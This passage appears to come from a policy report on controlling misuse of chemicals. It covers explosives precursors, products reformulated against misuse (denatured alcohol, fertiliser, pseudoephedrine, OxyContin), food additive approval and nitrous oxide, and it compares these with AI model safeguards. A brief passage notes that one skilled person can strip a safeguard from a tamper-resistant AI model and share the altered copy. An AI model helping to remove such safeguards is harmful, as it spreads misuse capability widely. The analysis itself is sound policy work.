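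Some evidence suggests that the weapons have changed. The European Commission's *Delegated acts of the Commission under Regulation 2019/1148* (2023) quotes Europol, the EU's police agency, as reporting that home-made explosives remained the preferred weapon of jihadist terrorists. One well-known type had become less common, while simpler mixtures made from purchased precursors were increasing in 2021. Terrorists may have switched mixtures in response to the controls, but fashions in online bomb-making manuals could also explain the change.

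The official lists did not change in response. Between July 2019 and October 2023, the Commission considered adding new chemicals but added none, and it left the strength limits unchanged. With drug precursors, by contrast, the EU has repeatedly had to list new replacements. Bomb-makers buy too little to support an industry that designs chemicals for them, and they can still use ordinary products.

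Enforcement has been uneven. Four countries, including Poland and Czechia, were still preparing new legislation according to the Commission's 2025 list. The regulation also applies in Northern Ireland, where the Northern Ireland Office (2025) was still consulting on the changes needed to implement it fully more than four years after it took effect.

The UK government has acknowledged how little it knows about the effects of its controls. In 2018 it estimated that adding chemicals to them would cost businesses £0.5 million a year, but warned that sellers might not comply and that misuse might not fall, or might move elsewhere. In an earlier assessment, it could not fully work out the impact of a ban because it lacked evidence on how many people used the chemicals at home.

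The EU law may soon change. In July 2024 the European Commission invited comments on a revision that might also cover other high-risk chemicals usable in attacks, according to Europalov's *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff (revisjonsforslag 2024)*, a Norwegian guide to EU legislation. In 2025 the Commission consulted the public on the regulation's effectiveness, costs and impact on fundamental rights, according to its *Marketing and use of explosives precursors*. In *ProtectEU* (2025), the Commission promised a legislative proposal for 2026. In its February 2026 counter-terrorism agenda, it said it was still reviewing the regulation.

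### The United States

The United States has no federal law as broad as the EU regulation, even though its deadliest domestic terrorist attack used a fertiliser bomb. Timothy McVeigh and Terry Nichols killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995 with fertiliser that Nichols had bought from a farm cooperative under a false name. In 2007 Congress ordered the Department of Homeland Security to regulate sales of ammonium nitrate. The department proposed rules in 2011 but never completed them.

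In 2018 the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, published *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks by Restricting Access to Explosive Precursor Chemicals* for the Department of Homeland Security. The report recommended controlling several chemicals together, to make it harder to substitute one for another, and giving more attention to retail sales, especially online.

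The National Academies' committee compared a ban on sales to the public, a licensing scheme and a register of purchases, but did not choose among them. It asked the department to analyse their costs and effects in more detail first, and recommended more federal support for voluntary measures. This caution was reasonable because there was little evidence on how well any of the three worked.

The main federal security programme for dangerous chemicals protected the sites that held them but did not check retail customers. Under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which began in 2007, high-risk sites had to secure their stocks against theft and sabotage. The government also checked people with access to these sites against its terrorist watchlist. The programme covered about 3,200 sites when Congress let it expire on 28 July 2023. Federal officials then lost the power to inspect the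 sites, enforce their security plans or vet their staff.

Congress had still not revived the programme by mid-2025, so sites had only voluntary guidance. The agency that ran it says its vetting had identified more than ten people with possible links to terrorism who had or were seeking access to dangerous chemicals. The lapse also weakens any future system of buyer checks, because someone a seller turns away can still try to steal the chemical or get a job where it is kept.

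## Products reformulated to resist misuse

A check on buyers won't stop someone who plans to misuse the product but whose papers are in order, as Breivik's would have been. Manufacturers can instead change the product so that it still serves its lawful purpose but is less useful for the unwanted one, which spares them from having to judge buyers. This is the closest chemical parallel to removing a capability from an AI model or blocking users' access to it.

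Reformulating a product can make misuse impossible if it removes the substance people misuse. More often the substance is still there and is only harder to get at. This stops some people, but others undo the change, look for an unaltered version or switch to a different product.

A reformulation can add no more to the cost of a drug habit than the user's cheapest way around it. Suppose that undoing the change would cost a user $50 a week, that leftover stock of the old version costs $30 a week more than before, and that another drug, which the user likes just as well, costs $10 a week more. The reformulation then adds $10 a week to the cost of the habit, and a formula that cost $500 a week to undo would still add only $10.

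### Denatured alcohol during Prohibition

In 1906 Congress exempted industrial alcohol from the federal tax on spirits, provided that manufacturers first denatured it, which means making it unfit to drink by adding substances that taste foul or are poisonous. One common additive was methanol, or wood alcohol, which can blind or kill. Congress wanted to give makers of varnish, dyes and fuel cheap alcohol without losing the tax on drink. As long as people could buy ordinary whiskey legally, few had a reason to drink denatured alcohol.

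From 1920, Prohibition banned the sale of alcoholic drinks in the United States, but industry went on using denatured alcohol in large quantities. Bootleggers stole it or bought it through front companies, then hired chemists to remove the additives that made it unfit to drink. Deborah Blum, a journalist who has written a history of poisoning in this period, reports a Treasury estimate that thieves took about 60 million gallons a year by the mid-1920s.

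The government kept changing the formulas, and at the start of 1927 it introduced versions with more methanol. Officials expected people to avoid alcohol they knew was dangerous, but customers in illegal bars could not tell where a drink had come from or how well the bootlegger had cleaned it. In New York City alone, Blum counts about 400 deaths from poisonous alcohol in 1926 and 700 in 1927. Charles Norris, the city's chief medical examiner, publicly blamed the government and pointed out that most victims were poor people who bought the cheapest drink. Supporters of Prohibition replied that anyone who drank industrial alcohol was committing suicide.

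Blum also cites an estimate that the federal policy had killed at least 10,000 people by the end of Prohibition in 1933. This figure is very uncertain, because some victims drank methanol that had never been part of a government formula, and manufacturers had used poisonous additives long before Prohibition. Still, deaths in New York rose in 1927, the opposite of what the officials had hoped for.

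A rule on Jamaica ginger, a medicine with a high alcohol content, went wrong in a similar way. The government allowed its sale if it contained enough ginger to make it unpleasant to drink. In 1930 two Boston dealers replaced some of the ginger with an industrial chemical that passed the government's test but damaged the nerves, leaving tens of thousands of people with partly paralysed limbs.

In both cases, the person who undid the change did not suffer the consequences. A bootlegger's chemist only had to make the alcohol good enough to sell, not safe to drink. Strengthening the poison therefore made misuse more harmful mostly to the drinkers.

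After Prohibition ended in 1933, drinkers could buy ordinary spirits again and had little reason to risk industrial alcohol. Manufacturers still denature it, now often with an intensely bitter agent that discourages drinking without making the alcohol more poisonous.

### Diluted fertiliser in Northern Ireland and Afghanistan

Calcium ammonium nitrate (CAN) is ammonium nitrate fertiliser mixed with chalk or limestone, which makes it harder to detonate. The British government banned the purer kind in Northern Ireland during the conflict there. According to ProtectUK, a British counter-terrorism advice service, it is still illegal to import or possess fertiliser with more than 79% ammonium nitrate in Northern Ireland without a licence, and most fertiliser there is based on CAN.

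The ban did not end fertiliser bombs. A veteran of the anti-terrorist campaign told BBC News that the Irish Republican Army worked out how to use CAN within four weeks. That is one man's recollection, but the group later set off very large fertiliser bombs in the 1990s. In 1998 the National Academies concluded that no known technique would drastically reduce ammonium nitrate's power in large bombs without seriously harming its use as a fertiliser.

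*Fertilizers & Chemistry* (2012), by JIEDDO, the Pentagon's office for countering home-made bombs, notes that many manufacturers nevertheless adopted diluted formulas, but that terrorists had developed "several easy techniques" to defeat them. By then the office was dealing with the results in Afghanistan, where American forces encountered about 16,500 bombs in 2011, according to GAO's *Combating Terrorism* (2012). About 80% had a home-made main charge, and more than 80% of those charges came from calcium ammonium nitrate (CAN) made at two factories in Pakistan.

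Afghanistan banned calcium ammonium nitrate (CAN) fertiliser in 2010 and Pakistan prohibited its export, so smugglers hid it under other goods on trucks. The Pentagon estimated that the bomb-makers used about 240 tons a year, less than 0.1% of what the two factories could produce. A safer formula would have had to replace almost all of the old fertiliser, because even one unaltered bag in a thousand could have supplied every bomb.

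Johnson, a GAO official, told Congress in *Counterterrorism* (2012) that a panel of experts had agreed insurgents could easily replace CAN with other materials, such as potassium chlorate, an ingredient of matches. Bomb-makers were already switching. The following shares of all bombs come from GAO, General Michael Barbero's testimony in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Terrorist Networks in Pakistan and the Proliferation of IEDs* (2013), and Pentagon figures in The Washington Times (2013).

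| | CAN | Potassium chlorate |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | At least 64% | 13% |
| December 2012 | About 60% | 23% |
| Mid-2013 | About 38% | 36% |

The officials did not count exactly the same set of bombs each time, so small differences mean little, but the overall shift is large. No new formula had reached the market, so reformulation did not cause it. Barbero, who ran the Pentagon office, said that insurgents considered potassium chlorate a more effective explosive. Even a new fertiliser that resisted misuse perfectly would have affected little more than a third of the bombs in 2013, and the bomb-makers already had a replacement they seemed to prefer.

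The search for such a fertiliser did not go well. In 2013 *Fertilizer that fizzles in a homemade bomb could save lives*, from Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory, announced that a Sandia engineer had found an additive that prevented detonation. A colleague had confirmed the chemistry on a small scale, and Sandia gave the formula away free, but it could not test bombs. The Portland Press Herald reports that when Pentagon scientists did, the additive reduced the blast pressure by only about 5%, and their leader said, "This was not a success."

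Another altered fertiliser, from the American company Honeywell, did better. According to Scientific American's *A Fertilizer Good for Only Growing Things, Not Destroying Them*, federal testers could not make it explode by mixing it with diesel or other fuels, and the Department of Homeland Security certified it as a non-explosive alternative. That result applies to the product used as sold, but the history of CAN shows that tests also have to allow for people who treat the product first.

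The Pakistani manufacturer, Fatima Group, at first refused to cooperate. During 2013 it began to track its bags by lot number, stopped sales in two border provinces and tested a version that was harder to detonate. The Washington Times (2014) reports that the new version was still experimental in April 2014, when most American troops were preparing to leave. Fatima could start the other two measures, which were controls on distribution, within months.

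### Cold medicine that resists conversion

In the 2010s, two American companies sold pseudoephedrine tablets designed to be harder to turn into methamphetamine. Acura Pharmaceuticals sold Nexafed, and Westport Pharmaceuticals sold Zephrex-D. According to Pharmacy Times (2015), the appeal was that patients would keep an effective decongestant while illegal producers lost an ingredient.

The DEA said Westport should not claim that Zephrex-D was extraction-proof, according to The Pink Sheet's *Tamper-Resistant Pseudoephedrine Sparks Pharmacies' Interest*. Federal law lets the government exempt a product from the retail sales limits on cold medicine only if nobody can use it to make methamphetamine. A tablet that merely slowed conversion or reduced its yield would not qualify, so both products stayed behind the counter with ordinary pseudoephedrine.

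The strict standard gives manufacturers little reward for a partial improvement. A tablet that yielded half as much methamphetamine would force a small producer of the drug to buy twice as many boxes, which the sales limits make inconvenient. But the producer could avoid this by buying the ordinary brand, which most pharmacies still stocked.

Some pharmacies removed that option by selling only the resistant tablets. A chain in Ohio and West Virginia began replacing its ordinary 30 mg tablets with Nexafed, and Pharmacy Times credits such decisions with substantially reducing methamphetamine production in those communities. This is weak evidence, since producers could have bought ordinary tablets in the next town. Reformulating American tablets also could not affect the Mexican producers who by then supplied most of the market.

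In the mid-2000s many manufacturers tried a more complete solution, replacing pseudoephedrine with phenylephrine, another decongestant that is hard to turn into methamphetamine. These products could return to open shelves, but phenylephrine tablets do not seem to relieve a blocked nose. Advisers to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates American medicines, unanimously reached that conclusion in 2023. The agency proposed removing the ingredient from such products the next year, after customers had been buying them for nearly two decades. The reformulation prevented misuse, but it also removed the ingredient that worked.

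### OxyContin and the shift to heroin

OxyContin is a prescription painkiller that releases a large dose of the opioid oxycodone over about twelve hours. People who misused it had found ways to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 its manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, replaced it with a tablet that is hard to crush and turns to gel when wet. Purdue stopped shipping the old version, and in 2013 the FDA refused to allow generic copies of it. Unlike buyers of cold medicine, OxyContin users soon had no lawful source of the unaltered product.

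The reformulated OxyContin tablet deterred many people who had misused the drug. Cicero and Ellis surveyed people entering treatment for opioid addiction for a 2015 study in *JAMA Psychiatry*. The share who had misused OxyContin in the past month fell from 45% in 2009 to 26% in 2012, then levelled off. Among 88 people who had used both versions, 34% had defeated the new design. Another 43% had switched to swallowing the tablets and the remaining 23% had always swallowed them, and the design was not meant to stop people from swallowing too many.

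Whether reformulating OxyContin saved lives depends on what people who had misused it did instead. In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2019) looked for abrupt changes in trends, without assuming in advance that these came with the new tablet. Opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began to climb the following month. Heroin deaths grew faster in places where people had better access to heroin and opioids before the change, as one would expect if users were switching. Evans and colleagues estimate that a heroin death replaced each opioid death that the new tablet prevented, leaving the total unchanged.

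*Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been before 2010. The reformulated tablet reached every state at once, but it should have mattered most where many people misused the old one. Heroin deaths rose much more in those states immediately afterwards. States with heavy misuse of other painkillers did not show the same pattern, which makes a general opioid problem a less likely explanation.

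Alpert and colleagues attribute "a substantial share" of the increase in heroin deaths to the reformulation. An earlier version of their paper put the share at up to 80%, a figure that *How an abuse-deterrent drug created the heroin epidemic* (Bangor Daily News, 2017) helped to publicise. A comparison between states shows only how many more heroin deaths went with each additional percentage point of earlier misuse. To get a national total, one must multiply that number by the average rate of misuse and assume that a state with no misuse would have seen no effect.

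Other researchers blame the new tablet less. Compton, Jones and Baldwin argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2016 that heroin use was already growing before 2010, mainly because heroin had become cheaper, purer and easier to get. Federal figures partly support them. Heroin deaths rose from about 2,100 in 2006 to 3,300 in 2009, before the new tablet existed. But they then rose from about 3,000 in 2010 to 8,300 in 2013, more than four times as fast. Cheap heroin can explain why users had an alternative, but it less easily explains why deaths began rising faster after 2010.

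The timing has another possible explanation. Florida passed a law in 2010 against "pill mills", clinics that sold painkillers to almost anyone, and other states were expanding databases that tracked prescriptions. Florida's clinics had attracted customers from states such as Kentucky and West Virginia, where misuse was common. In a comparison between states, some of the effect of closing the clinics could therefore look like an effect of the new tablet.

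The evidence that reformulation pushed some users to heroin is strong, because the timing, the differences between states and the users' own accounts are all consistent. The 80% figure is much less certain. Neither economic study found a clear fall in total opioid deaths, and this matters more for judging the reformulation. In 2020, FDA advisers mostly accepted that the new tablet had reduced snorting and injecting of OxyContin, but not that it had reduced overdoses.

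Both economic studies cover only the first few years. A tablet that is harder to misuse might also prevent some people from becoming addicted, and that benefit would take longer to appear. But users who moved to heroin were buying from the illegal market when fentanyl entered it. Alpert and colleagues suggest that a switch to fentanyl may be one reason overall deaths did not fall more.

### Who has to undo the change

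The 34% who defeated the new OxyContin tablet had to do so again with every dose. Anyone without the patience or skill had to give up, swallow the tablet or find another drug. This is the most favourable situation for a manufacturer, because even a modest obstacle takes each user some effort every time.

With bootlegging, by contrast, one chemist could clean alcohol for thousands of customers, none of whom needed to know any chemistry. If that chemist cost $100 a day and treated enough alcohol for 10,000 drinks, the cleaning added a cent to the price of each drink. A formula that cost ten times as much to undo would have added another nine cents. Bomb-makers in Afghanistan were in between, since a small workshop could prepare material for many bombs but had to treat every new bag of fertiliser.

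A test in which ordinary users fail to undo a product's reformulation is weak evidence that it will prevent misuse if one skilled person can undo it for them and pass on the result. The same concern applies to tamper-resistant AI models, because the person who removes a safeguard can share the altered copy with everyone else with almost no effort.

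## Food additives: approval, conditions of use and nitrous oxide

Governments approve each preservative, colouring, sweetener or other food additive for particular foods, often up to a particular amount, and the supplier passes these limits on to the companies that buy it. Suppliers seldom need to make the additives themselves harder to misuse. In both the United States and the European Union, an additive is forbidden until someone has shown that it is safe. By contrast, companies can usually sell drug and explosives precursors freely until a government adds them to a control list.

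### What an American approval requires

The FDA regulates most American food as well as medicines. According to the National Academies, a 1938 law gave it broad responsibility for substances added to food but fairly weak authority over them. A company could start using a new preservative without approval. To stop the company, the FDA had to show that the food contained something poisonous or harmful that might injure health.

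Congress reversed this burden of proof in the Food Additives Amendment of 1958. Under section 409 of the amended law, an additive is considered unsafe for a given use unless a regulation or an exemption covers that use. A company that wants a regulation must petition the FDA. The petition must identify the substance, explain how food producers will use it and how much they need, and include full reports of the safety tests. It must also describe a practical way to measure the additive in food, so that inspectors can check whether food exceeds the permitted limit.

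The petitioner must show with reasonable certainty that the additive is harmless under the intended conditions of use. The FDA normally allows people no more than a hundredth of the largest dose that did no harm to animals. If that dose is 50 mg per kilogram of body weight a day in rats, the limit for people is 0.5 mg per kilogram, or 30 mg a day for a 60 kg adult. If heavy consumers eat 300 g a day of the food the additive is used in, that food can contain at most 100 mg of the additive per kilogram, or 100 parts per million (ppm).

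Cancer is an exception to this reasoning about doses. The Delaney clause, which Merrill quotes in a law review article, forbids the FDA from treating an additive as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals at any dose. A similar clause covers colourings. In January 2025 the FDA used it to withdraw approval of the dye Red No. 3, which had caused tumours in male rats at high doses, although the agency said the mechanism does not occur in humans. Because the Delaney clause leaves regulators little discretion, it can be hard to sustain politically. When the FDA moved to ban the sweetener saccharin in 1977, Congress stopped it.

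### A preservative for peeled squash

Dehydroacetic acid slows the growth of mould and bacteria. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Dehydroacetic acid* rule permits the acid and its sodium salt only to preserve cut or peeled squash. No more than 65 ppm may remain in or on the prepared squash. The rule also sets purity standards and requires the supplier's label to give directions that keep the user within the limit.

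A company that prepares a tonne of peeled squash can therefore leave up to 65 g of the acid on it, or about 73 g of the sodium salt. The salt figure is higher because the limit counts only the acid, and part of the salt's weight is sodium. The limit applies to what remains on the squash, which may be much less than what the company puts in the washing tank. The company cannot easily work out the right strength for the tank from the 65 ppm limit, so the supplier's directions are useful.

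If the same company uses the preservative on peeled potatoes, the potatoes are unlawful even at 10 ppm, because no regulation covers that use. The FDA does not have to prove that they would hurt anyone, and it can check compliance by buying a packet and testing it.

Other additives are approved for many foods, each with its own limit. The Code of Federal Regulations allows one preservative at up to 33 ppm in canned soft drinks and 340 ppm in canned clams. At those limits, a 330 g soft drink and a 30 g serving of clams could each contain about 10 mg. Since the limits control the food producer's recipe but not how many cans somebody drinks, regulators have to allow for heavy consumers when they set them.

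### The European list and its second look at old additives

EU Regulation 1333/2008 also lists the permitted additives, each with an E number, and the foods that may contain them. It sets maximum levels for many additives and requires producers to use no more than they need of the others. An additive must be safe at the proposed level. It must also meet a technical need that producers cannot reasonably meet in another way, and its use must not mislead consumers.

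The EU also requires its food safety agency to reassess every additive approved before 20 January 2009. This programme covers more than 300 substances and was supposed to finish by the end of 2020, but some assessments came years later. One reassessment led the EU to ban titanium dioxide, a white pigment in sweets and baked goods, in 2022, after the agency concluded in 2021 that it could no longer rule out damage to DNA. The agency had not shown that titanium dioxide harmed anyone who ate it, but the EU can remove an additive from its permitted list once it loses confidence in the evidence of safety.

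American law has no comparable timetable. The *Fact Sheet* from HHS, the department that oversees the FDA, describes the agency's new process for reassessing substances already on the market as the first systematic one in its history.

### Permitted lists and prohibited lists

The two kinds of list differ most in how they treat a substance nobody has considered. Under a prohibited list, people may use it until the government notices it and adds it. European amphetamine producers exploited this by moving from one designer precursor to the next. A permitted list forbids the new substance until an authority has examined it, so a food company can't get around the list by slightly altering a molecule.

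Requiring approval before use delays useful additives as well as harmful ones, and some useful ones are never approved because no company expects to earn enough from them to pay for the tests. This is tolerable for food, where a few hundred additives meet most needs. A permitted list for all industrial chemicals would have to cover many thousands of substances and their uses, so governments have mostly restricted the few known to be dangerous.

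A permitted list also depends on people consulting it. It makes an unknown substance illegal to add to food but does not physically keep it out. Someone who intends to cheat can ignore a permitted list as easily as a list of prohibited substances, although the case is then simpler to prosecute because prosecutors need not prove that the substance was dangerous.

### Ingredients that companies approve themselves

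The American list has a large gap. The 1958 amendment exempted substances that qualified experts generally recognise as safe (GRAS). Congress had familiar ingredients such as salt and baking powder in mind, but the exemption also covers new ones. A company can decide for itself that its ingredient qualifies, without having to tell the FDA.

According to *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, the FDA's economic analysis of its proposed rule, a GRAS substance must meet the same safety standard as an approved additive. The evidence must also be public and generally accepted by experts. This test is stricter on paper, since an additive petition can rely on unpublished studies, but in practice the company that profits from the ingredient decides whether it passes.

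Companies can notify the FDA voluntarily. Between 1998 and March 2025, the FDA accepted 1,234 notices about human food for review. Of the 1,144 it had closed, 924 ended with a letter saying it had no questions and 17 with a finding that the evidence was insufficient. In the other 203, the company asked the FDA to stop its review.

Withdrawals were therefore about twelve times as common as rejections. A company may withdraw a notice to gather more data or to avoid an unfavourable reply. *Secret GRAS*, a study by the Environmental Working Group, an American campaign organisation, describes a Japanese company that twice submitted a notice for GABA, which some people take to help them sleep. The company withdrew both after the FDA raised concerns, including missing studies of reproductive harm. Supplements containing GABA, including chocolates, are still on sale.

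Nobody knows how many ingredients companies have approved without telling the FDA. A 2011 study estimated about 1,000, based partly on interviews with people in the industry. The FDA treats this as a minimum and assumes between 1,000 and 3,000, counting both human and animal food. If the number is 2,000, companies have notified the FDA of about 40% of the ingredients they have approved. These figures leave out 1,740 flavourings approved by a panel that the flavour industry's trade association convened.

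A more widely quoted figure comes from EWG's *Almost all new food chemicals greenlighted by industry, not the FDA* (2025). Between 2000 and May 2025, companies submitted GRAS notices for 863 new substances and additive petitions for only 10, so almost 99% went through the easier GRAS route. EWG says these substances entered the market without federal safety review, which overstates the problem because the FDA did examine the notices, although it did not approve the ingredients. The count is good evidence that companies avoid petitions, but it leaves out ingredients that the FDA was never told about.

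Some of those have made people ill. In 2022 nearly 400 people became seriously ill after eating products with tara flour, a protein-rich ingredient made from the seeds of a South American tree. Its makers had not notified the FDA, which learned of a possible problem only after the illnesses began. In 2024 the agency decided that tara flour did not qualify as GRAS. In an earlier case, drinks companies added caffeine, which the FDA accepts in cola, to strong alcoholic drinks. Its safety in cola did not establish that it was safe with alcohol, and in 2010 the FDA warned four of these companies that the combination was unlawful.

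### The reform proposed in 2026

In March 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, directed the FDA to stop letting companies sell "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) substances without notifying the agency, according to Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026). The FDA published a proposed rule on 11 August 2026 and is taking comments until 9 December.

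The rule would require companies to file notices, with some exceptions, but not to obtain approval, because the FDA accepts that it lacks the legal power to require approval. Covington's *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that a company could still sell an ingredient before filing a notice and during the FDA's review.

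| Route to market | Who judges safety | Does the FDA learn of the use? | When sales can begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive petition | The FDA | Yes | After it issues a regulation |
| Voluntary GRAS notice | The company, though the FDA can object | Yes | At any time |
| No notice | The company | Often only if something goes wrong | At any time |
| Compulsory notice, as proposed | The company, though the FDA can object | Yes, if the company complies | At any time |

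The penalty for not filing is weak. The FDA does not propose to treat food as unlawful just because a company failed to notify it, and would only consider the failure when choosing which substances to investigate. A company with poor evidence may therefore choose not to file and hope the FDA never notices. Since companies with solid evidence lose little by filing, the companies most likely to ignore the rule are those whose ingredients most need review.

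Under the proposal, withdrawing a notice would have slightly more serious consequences than it does now. *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notifications for Ingredients Introduced to U.S. Food Supply* (Henderson, 2026) reports that a company that asked the FDA to stop a review would no longer have met its duty to notify. If the FDA instead found the company's evidence insufficient, the company would still have met that duty, but the finding could lead to action against the ingredient.

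For ingredients already on sale, companies could file a short form within a year of the rule taking effect. It would name the substance and its uses but would not have to include evidence of safety. In *A Regulatory Mirage*, a Consumer Reports critique, Ronholm and Hansen (2026) call this a loophole and doubt that the FDA has enough staff for the extra work. The staffing objection matters more, because even a simple list of ingredients would help if someone had time to investigate the suspicious ones.

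The FDA estimates that the rule would cost about $10.5 million a year but lacks the data to quantify its benefits. If the agency issues the rule as proposed, companies will not have to file full notices until about 20 months later. States could move faster, but in November 2026 New York Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed a bill that would have banned three additives and made companies disclose the ingredients they had approved themselves, according to Post Journal's *Hochul vetoes food additive, ingredient disclosure bill* (2026). The state Assembly had passed the bill 106 to 32.

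### Substances that nobody asked to use

Even a strict approval system examines only the substances that somebody proposes to use. Three of the best-known food scandals of this century involved industrial chemicals that no company would have submitted for approval.

Sudan I is a red dye used in products such as waxes and shoe polish. It causes tumours in laboratory animals, and the EU does not permit it in food. Some traders added it to old or poor-quality chilli powder to make the powder look fresh. After French inspectors found the dye in 2003, the EU began to require test results with chilli imports. But in February 2005, a laboratory in Italy found it in British Worcester sauce, whose maker had used chilli powder bought before the tests became compulsory.

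The sauce was an ingredient in many other foods, including ready meals and sausages. British authorities and companies traced it through the supply chain and withdrew more than 400 products. The EU's general traceability rule, in Regulation 178/2002, had applied for only seven weeks. The rule does not require a business to record which incoming batch went into which outgoing product, so a company without these records may have to recall much more than the contaminated batch. The recall prevented people from eating a great deal of the affected food, although some of the dye had already been in circulation for more than two years. British officials considered the risk to any one person very small.

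In 2008 investigators found that suppliers in China had watered down milk and added melamine, an ingredient of plastics, to hide the dilution. Dairies paid for milk partly according to its protein content, but the usual test estimated protein by measuring nitrogen. Melamine is two-thirds nitrogen, so each gram of it registered as more than four grams of protein. The milk went into infant formula, and according to the Chinese government, about 300,000 babies became ill and six died.

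The test caught ordinary dilution, but cheats who knew how it worked could imitate what it measured. Regulators had been warned the year before, when melamine in Chinese wheat gluten killed cats and dogs in the United States. Laboratories could find melamine easily once they tested for it directly, and in 2010 the international food standards body limited it to 1 mg per kilogram in powdered infant formula. Tracing the milk to its source was harder, because collecting stations had mixed milk from many farms.

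In 2023, health officials in North Carolina investigated several children with high levels of lead in their blood and found that they had all eaten the same brand of apple and cinnamon purée. The FDA warned the public in late October, and the manufacturer recalled the purée pouches. Investigators traced the cinnamon from the factory in Ecuador to a company that had ground it. Cinnamon samples contained up to about 5,000 ppm of lead. They also contained chromium, which suggested that the lead came from lead chromate, a yellow pigment that makes spices look brighter and weigh more. American health authorities counted more than 500 confirmed, probable or suspected cases.

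The FDA could stop the purée at the border, but it had little power over a grinder that did not export to the United States. Inspectors also found pouches still on the shelves of one discount chain in December, weeks after the recall began, although the records showed which retailers had received them.

In the cinnamon case, the contamination was discovered through children's blood tests, so people had been eating the purée for some time before tracing began. Suppose, with invented numbers, that shops sell 10,000 contaminated pouches a week and nobody notices for 20 weeks. Good records might shorten the recall from four weeks to one, which would reduce the number of pouches sold by about 13%, from 240,000 to 210,000. With poor records and a four-week recall, a test that found the lead after two weeks would reduce it to 60,000.

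Bangladesh has had more success in preventing this kind of fraud. Researchers from Stanford University and icddr,b, a Bangladeshi health research institute, found that turmeric processors were adding lead chromate to the spice. In 2019 the country's food safety authority publicised the danger, tested turmeric in a major wholesale market with portable scanners and fined sellers. The share of market samples containing detectable lead fell from 47% in 2019 to zero in 2021. The study had no comparison country, but such a large, rapid fall is hard to explain without the campaign. Lead chromate was already illegal in turmeric, so enforcement and publicity probably caused the fall.

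### Why additive rules are easier to enforce than precursor controls

Most companies that buy an additive want to use it correctly. They have brands to protect, they can be sued, and using too much preservative wastes money and may spoil the taste.

Finished food products are also sold openly, so an inspector who doubts a company's records can take a packet from a shop and measure what is in it. Drug and explosives regulators can seldom test the finished product, because the people who misuse precursors hide what they make. These regulators have to stop the misuse at the point of supply or rely on the police to find it later.

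Good compliance with additive limits is therefore weak evidence that similar duties would restrain hostile users. The adulteration cases are a closer comparison, because the people responsible were trying to deceive their customers. Approval and labelling did very little to stop them. Authorities made progress once they knew which substance to look for and tested for it.

### Nitrous oxide and the whipped-cream cartridge

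Nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, is an anaesthetic and also a propellant for whipped cream. It dissolves in the cream under pressure and expands into bubbles when the pressure drops. The EU permits it as additive E 942, and American regulations list it as generally recognised as safe for this use. Some people buy the gas to inhale for a short high. This is a clear case of diversion, because the product is lawful, unaltered and often correctly labelled when it reaches the person who misuses it.

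Food additive rules do not help when people inhale nitrous oxide recreationally, because the gas never goes into food and testing food would not reveal the misuse. Inhaling it can cause suffocation, falls and car crashes. Frequent use also disables vitamin B12, which can damage the spinal cord and leave people unable to walk. Larger containers have made heavy use easier. A traditional cartridge holds 8 g, enough for one small dispenser of cream, but many sellers now offer cylinders that hold 600 g or more, as much as 75 cartridges.

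Suppliers of nitrous oxide for car engines often add a little sulphur dioxide, which makes the gas unpleasant to breathe. Makers of whipped-cream chargers cannot do this without ruining the cream. Limiting container size is more practical, because home cooks rarely need a large cylinder. Since January 2024, France has let the public buy only small cartridges, in boxes of no more than ten.

The Netherlands banned nitrous oxide from 1 January 2023, with exceptions for food, medicine and industry. A Dutch road-safety organisation had linked the gas to about 1,800 accidents in three years, 63 of them fatal. The ban appears to have shifted some of the danger to waste incinerators. Users had once returned empty cylinders for a deposit, but after the ban many cylinders went into household rubbish, and waste companies reported costly explosions.

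Britain had prohibited the supply of nitrous oxide for its psychoactive effect since 2016, but sellers could claim that they were supplying caterers. In March 2023 the government's drug advisers recommended against a full ban as out of proportion to the harm, and suggested tighter control of sales instead. Ministers went ahead with the ban, and since 8 November 2023 possessing the gas in order to inhale it has been punishable by up to two years in prison, and unlawful supply by up to 14 years. Caterers need no licence, but a seller who is reckless about a customer's purpose commits an offence. The seller must therefore judge the buyer's purpose, much as a distributor of explosives precursors does.

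The effect of such a ban is easy to misjudge from survey data. In England and Wales, the share of people aged 16 to 24 who reported using nitrous oxide in the past year fell from 8.7% in the year to March 2020 to 3.9% in the year to June 2022. This fall came before the ban, probably in part because the pandemic closed clubs and festivals. If ministers had introduced the ban in 2020, it would have seemed to cause the fall. Any decline after 2023 could likewise have other causes. Deaths are too rare to show whether the ban worked, with 56 registered in England and Wales between 2001 and 2020.

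US deaths from nitrous oxide poisoning rose from 23 in 2010 to 156 in 2023 (Yockey and Hoopsick, *JAMA Network Open*, 2025). In March 2025, the FDA advised consumers not to inhale the gas and named several brands. Parents of victims were still urging Congress to pass a bipartisan bill in September 2026 (Graham, *Nationwide Coalition of Parents Travel to D.C. to Demand Congress Take Action*, 2026).

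States and cities have acted sooner, mostly by restricting certain shops. South Carolina's legislature passed a bill against recreational nitrous oxide products in June 2026 (WTMA, *New state law prohibits nitrous oxide usage and sales for minors*, 2026). Since 1 October, Florida has prohibited smoke and vape shops from selling or keeping the gas (Winn, *Meg’s Law takes effect in Florida, banning nitrous oxide sales*, 2026). A week after that ban took effect, the Los Angeles city council voted to stop cannabis and smoke shops from selling it (Rynning, *LA City Council votes to ban weed and smoke shops from selling*, 2026). Sonoma County, also in California, moved towards restrictions after officials linked the gas to four deaths there since 2018 (Maripuu, *Sonoma County moves to crack down on nitrous oxide sales*, 2026).

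These laws use the type of shop as a sign of what its customers want. Few cooks buy supplies from a vape shop, so the burden on lawful users is small, and sales clerks don't have to guess a customer's intentions. But buyers can still go to websites, kitchenware shops or smoke shops outside the city, and some shops may disobey the law. ABC 10 News San Diego's *Ocean Beach smoke shop sued by DA for alleged improper nitrous oxide* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the San Diego district attorney sued a smoke shop that had allegedly sold the gas.

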